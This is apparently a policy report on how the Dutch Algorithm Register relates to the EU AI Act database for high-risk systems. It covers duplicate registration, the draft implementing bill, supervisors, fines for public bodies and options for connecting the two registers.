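For a high-risk system, officials have to describe the same risks and oversight in two places and keep both descriptions up to date. If they update only one, citizens and supervisors will read different accounts of the same system. This double work will be hardest for small organisations. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) has observed that they more often lag behind on transparency because they have little capacity to manage new technology while also using it.

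The extra work is limited, however. Very few Dutch entries are in category A, and a public deployer fills in only five fields per system in the EU database. Most of the effort goes into the impact assessments, which the AI Act and privacy law require with or without the Dutch register. Abolishing the register to avoid duplication would therefore save little work on high-risk systems and would remove the public descriptions of more than a thousand other algorithms.

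A current case shows what could be lost. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December, citing the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, that the Benefits office still uses an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them help. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted the help, and the office had found most of them through the algorithm. In May 2025 the Court of Audit reported serious flaws in the algorithm. The court also worried that the office might use what parents shared with their counsellors to detect fraud, since staff who look for abuse could read the counsellors' notes.

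The office has not registered the algorithm, so parents cannot check how it works. The algorithm selects people for help and does not decide on their benefits, so it may well fall outside Annex III, even if it counts as AI. The EU database would then not include it, and the Dutch register would be the natural place for parents to look.

The argument that the two registers serve different readers is sound in principle. A supervisor needs the EU database, which links providers to deployers, to find out which public bodies in Europe use a particular product, while a resident needs the Dutch entry to find out why the municipality uses that product and under which law. Public bodies can benefit from the Dutch register too. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), staff at the consumer and competition authority ACM said that the register had helped give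 them a clearer picture of their own algorithms.

But the argument depends on residents being able to understand the entries, and the auditors could not confirm this for a third of the entries they sampled. It also justifies publishing two descriptions but not writing them separately. A municipality with a new high-risk system would do best to finish its impact assessments first and take the text for both registers from them.

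## Will the Dutch register feed the EU database or stand beside it?

For now, the two registers will remain separate. The Dutch government does not appear to have decided whether to connect them, and the rules in its draft law implementing the AI Act do not mention the Algorithm Register. Public bodies should therefore expect to enter each high-risk system twice.

### What the government has said

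In October 2024, the DENK MP Ergin asked how the government would get every high-risk AI system into "the register" before the European deadline, treating the Algorithm Register and the EU database as the same thing. Szabó, then state secretary for digitalisation, distinguished between them in his answer of 8 January 2025. Their exchange, *Vragen van het lid Ergin (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Ergin and Szabó, 2025), is the clearest official statement on how the registers relate.

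Szabó referred to the ministries' promise to enter their high-risk systems in the Algorithm Register by the end of 2025. He also referred to the legal duty on providers and deployers to register in the EU database, and added that nobody yet knew exactly how that database would be designed. He did not say whether an entry in one register would count towards the other.

He also told Ergin that a supervisor would be able to penalise organisations that fail to register a high-risk system in the EU database or misjudge its risk. This was part of his reason for rejecting the Court of Audit's concern that public bodies have an incentive to understate the risk of their systems. But no Dutch supervisor can impose such penalties until the implementing law is in force, so the penalties are not yet a deterrent.

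In August 2025, the government added tools for the AI Act to the Algorithm Register's website, according to Digital Government's *New tools to help implement AI Act* (2025). Officials can use a guide to check whether their software counts as AI, save their answers from a decision tool as a PDF, and export lists of requirements to a spreadsheet. These files are for an organisation's own records and managers. Because officials can now prepare for the AI Act on the website, it would be a convenient place to start an EU registration, but these tools do not submit one.

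The suggestion to connect the registers came from an analysis for the VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities. In *Uitvoeringsanalyse Digital Decade AI-verordening* (2024), Schram, van Zutphen and van Beek recommended exploring a connection to avoid double work, but were not sure it would be practical. Municipalities that buy the same application can describe it differently in the Dutch register and even rate its risk differently, so the entries might first have to become better and more uniform.

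Both registers use the AI Act's definition of a high-risk system, so software connecting them would not have to convert between definitions. It would, however, copy any mistakes in classification.

The Interior Ministry was represented on the committee that oversaw the VNG study, so it presumably knew about the recommendation. Szabó's answer to Ergin the following month did not mention it.

### What the duties will require of municipalities

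In the VNG study, Schram and colleagues expect the EU database to change how municipalities buy and introduce software, with a missing registration becoming a ground for excluding a supplier. They also recommend an AI compliance officer. Depending on the municipality's size, this could be a new job or an extra task for someone who already does similar work.

The study drew on five groups of municipal specialists, including lawyers, finance staff and AI experts. It concluded that municipalities were not yet equipped for the AI Act and needed more staff, expertise and money. It describes the types of cost but gives no amounts, and calls for a proper calculation so that the government can compensate municipalities adequately. Registration is only one of many duties in the study, so a total for the whole AI Act would not show the cost of registration alone.

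The VNG study proposes that municipalities jointly ask software suppliers whether their AI systems comply with the Act and record the answers in the municipalities' joint software catalogue. That would save 342 municipalities from each sending the same questions to the same companies. If the catalogue also contained the web address of each product's EU entry, municipalities could copy that address into their own registrations.

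The government uses the Uitvoerbaarheidstoets Decentrale Overheden (UDO) to check whether local authorities can carry out new tasks. A planning list of December 2025, *Overzicht te verzenden brieven in 2026* (2025), scheduled a progress letter on the AI Act UDO for the second quarter of 2026. The list gave the same quarter for the audits of the Algorithm Register and the Algorithm Framework, but the government did not publish those audits until October. The UDO is the obvious place for the calculation requested in the VNG study.

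### The implementing bill

The AI Act applies directly in the Netherlands, but a Dutch law has to appoint the supervisors and give them their powers. On 20 April 2026, the government published a draft of this law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, for consultation until 1 June. In a summary on Conventus Law, the law firm Bird & Bird described the aim as "pure and low-burden" implementation, without national requirements on top of the European ones.

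That aim makes the bill an unlikely place to require use of the Algorithm Register. Chapters 1 to 7, which contain the bill's own rules, neither require public bodies to use the register nor provide for sending its entries to the EU database. Parliament could still amend the bill to add either provision.

The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat (2026) told parliament that it proposed ten supervisors:

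| Supervisor | Field |
|---|---|
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Most of Annex III, including benefits, recruitment, education, law enforcement and migration |
| RDI (digital infrastructure) and ILT (transport and environment) | Critical infrastructure and some products |
| AFM and DNB (financial markets and the central bank) | Credit and insurance decisions by financial institutions |
| NVWA, NLA and IGJ (consumer products, labour and health) | Other AI in regulated products |
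| Procurator general at the Supreme Court; chair of the Council of State's judicial division | AI that courts use in administering justice |

Most municipalities will therefore deal with the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which also wants a legal duty to use the national register. Under the bill, the authority could fine a municipality for a missing EU entry, but still not for a missing Dutch one. A municipality with little time will complete the EU entry first. Municipalities could then neglect the Dutch register unless they can easily reuse the EU text there.

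The bill appears not to have reached parliament yet. In a note, the ministry's Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering expected it to go to the cabinet around the summer and then to the Council of State, which advises on all bills. Supervisors were meanwhile checking whether they could carry out their new tasks. The financial markets supervisor, the AFM, sent its findings on 11 June (*Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening*, 2026). The government will submit the bill to parliament only after it has dealt with the Council of State's advice and secured all the funding.

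Money may be the hardest part. The ministry said in April that supervisors might need extra funds or have to shift money from other work. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), MPs from several parties asked when the funding would be clear and whether the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could handle so many tasks. The subject came up again in El Boujdaini and Kathmann's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s. over inventariseren wat nodig* (2026), a motion dated 17 November on listing what supervision of the AI Act needs.

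The government accepted in April that the implementing law would probably be late. The Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, which is less than a year from now. If the law is not in force by then, public bodies will still have to register, but nobody in the Netherlands will be able to fine them for not registering. The government confirmed in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024) that supervisors can use their powers only once the law is in force. It added that people harmed by prohibited AI could go to the civil courts in the meantime. The courts would be of little use against a missing database entry, because a citizen would struggle to show what damage it had caused.

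### Can a public body be fined?

Dutch public authorities could be fined for breaching the registration rules if parliament passes the bill as drafted. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far supervisors may fine public authorities. The Dutch bill lets supervisors impose fines and contains no general exemption for ministries, municipalities or other public bodies. The maximum fine for a registration offence is the amount in Article 99(4) of the AI Act, which is €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

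The bill lists breaches of Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, and of two paragraphs of Article 49 as offences. It omits Article 49(3), which requires public deployers to register their use. Failing to register is still an offence, because the bill also covers breaches of Article 26, and Article 26(8) requires public deployers to comply with Article 49. Stating this outright would make the law easier for municipalities to understand.

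Supervisors must consider the circumstances, such as whether the body acted deliberately or negligently. A small municipality that registers a system a few weeks late is very unlikely to be fined anywhere near the maximum. The supervisor can also order the body to correct the violation, and may charge it for the costs of supervision at rates the minister will set.

The exception is AI that courts use in administering justice. To protect judicial independence, the two supervisors of these systems would not have the bill's enforcement powers, including the power to fine. But the exception depends on what the system does, so if a court used AI to rank job applicants, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would supervise it and could impose a fine.

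### A missing register for critical infrastructure

AI safety components in critical infrastructure need a separate national registration, and the government has not yet said where. In December 2024, the VNG study called for a decision. Sixteen months later, the draft bill's article on the subject, Article 7.2, contained only a heading and the letters "PM", a Dutch abbreviation for something to be filled in later. The bill's list of fines does not mention this registration.

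The Algorithm Register is an obvious candidate for registering high-risk AI systems used in infrastructure, since it already exists and its category A includes them. But it is a public website for government bodies, and private companies also supply and operate these systems. Publishing some details, such as how software controls a water network, could help an attacker. The government would have to either open the register to companies and add a secure section, or set up a separate register with the two infrastructure supervisors.

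If it chose the Algorithm Register, part of the register would have a legal basis for the first time. The ministry would then need to build secure access and identity checks, which could also help connect the register to the EU database.

### Three possible arrangements

How far the registers can be connected depends on the Commission, which is building the EU database and has a trial version online with test data. Article 71 of the AI Act requires the public part to be machine-readable, so Dutch software should be able to read it. The article does not require the Commission to accept entries from other software, and it is unclear whether the finished database will offer bulk upload or a machine interface for submitting entries. The Dutch government could ask for such an interface through the European AI Board, where each member state has a representative. The Commission must consult the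 board when it updates the database's specifications.

| | Separate entries | Links between entries | One entry sent to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal changes | None | None; a new field in the Publication Standard would help | Permission to submit for each body; a statute if the route is compulsory |
| Technology | None | Permanent web addresses | An interface that accepts entries, identity checks and extra Dutch fields |
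| Liable for errors in the EU entry | The public body | The public body | The public body |
| Who favours it | No stated supporter; the current default | No stated supporter | The VNG study wants a connection explored, without choosing a design |

Entering systems separately in the two databases takes little work while there are so few high-risk systems. The Dutch register listed 31 at the end of 2025, and public bodies would fill in about 155 fields in total to add them to the EU database. It would be hard to justify building an interface between the two databases to save so little work.

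The calculation changes if many municipalities buy the same high-risk product. If 200 of them used one recruitment system, each would have to register its own use, producing 200 nearly identical entries. Even then, a simpler solution may be for a joint service organisation to make the entries for all its municipalities. This is probably possible because the EU form has a field for a person who submits information on the deployer's behalf.

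Links between the two registers would mainly help readers. A resident could go from the municipality's explanation in Dutch to the supplier's technical description, and a supervisor could go the other way to find the legal basis. The deployer's EU form has no field for a Dutch web address, but a municipality could presumably put one in a summary. Links would save officials little typing, so they would barely reduce the double work that concerned the VNG. The public also could not follow links to systems in the EU database's secure section.

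Sending one entry to both the Dutch register and the EU database could save the most work, but it would be hard to set up. The Dutch form would have to include the link to the provider's entry and full summaries of the assessments. Officials would have to complete it before first use, and a body that withholds its Dutch entry would still have to send the EU one. Police and migration systems would need a secure route or would have to be left out.

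The Interior Ministry could probably offer this as a voluntary service without a new statute, provided each body authorises it to submit entries. Making it the only permitted route would probably require a statute, because that would add a national requirement to the European one.

Even with a shared form, the legal duty would stay with the municipality rather than pass to the ministry. If the ministry's software failed to deliver an entry and the municipality started using the AI system anyway, the municipality would breach the AI Act, though a supervisor could take the cause into account when deciding on a fine. The municipality would still need confirmation from the EU database, not just the Dutch register, before switching the system on.

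Copying data from the EU database into the Dutch register looks more practical than the reverse. The Dutch register could use the machine-readable EU data to fill in the supplier's name and the technical description, and the municipality would add the rest. The Commission would not have to accept anything from Dutch software. Descriptions of the same product would also become more uniform, which the VNG study described as a possible condition for connecting the registers. The ministry already offers templates from suppliers for the Dutch register, so the approach would not be entirely new.

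The ministry could use the same data to check the Dutch bodies in the public part of the EU database against those in category A of the Algorithm Register. If a system appears in only one of them, the ministry could ask the body why. There may be a legitimate reason, such as the later deadline for older systems.
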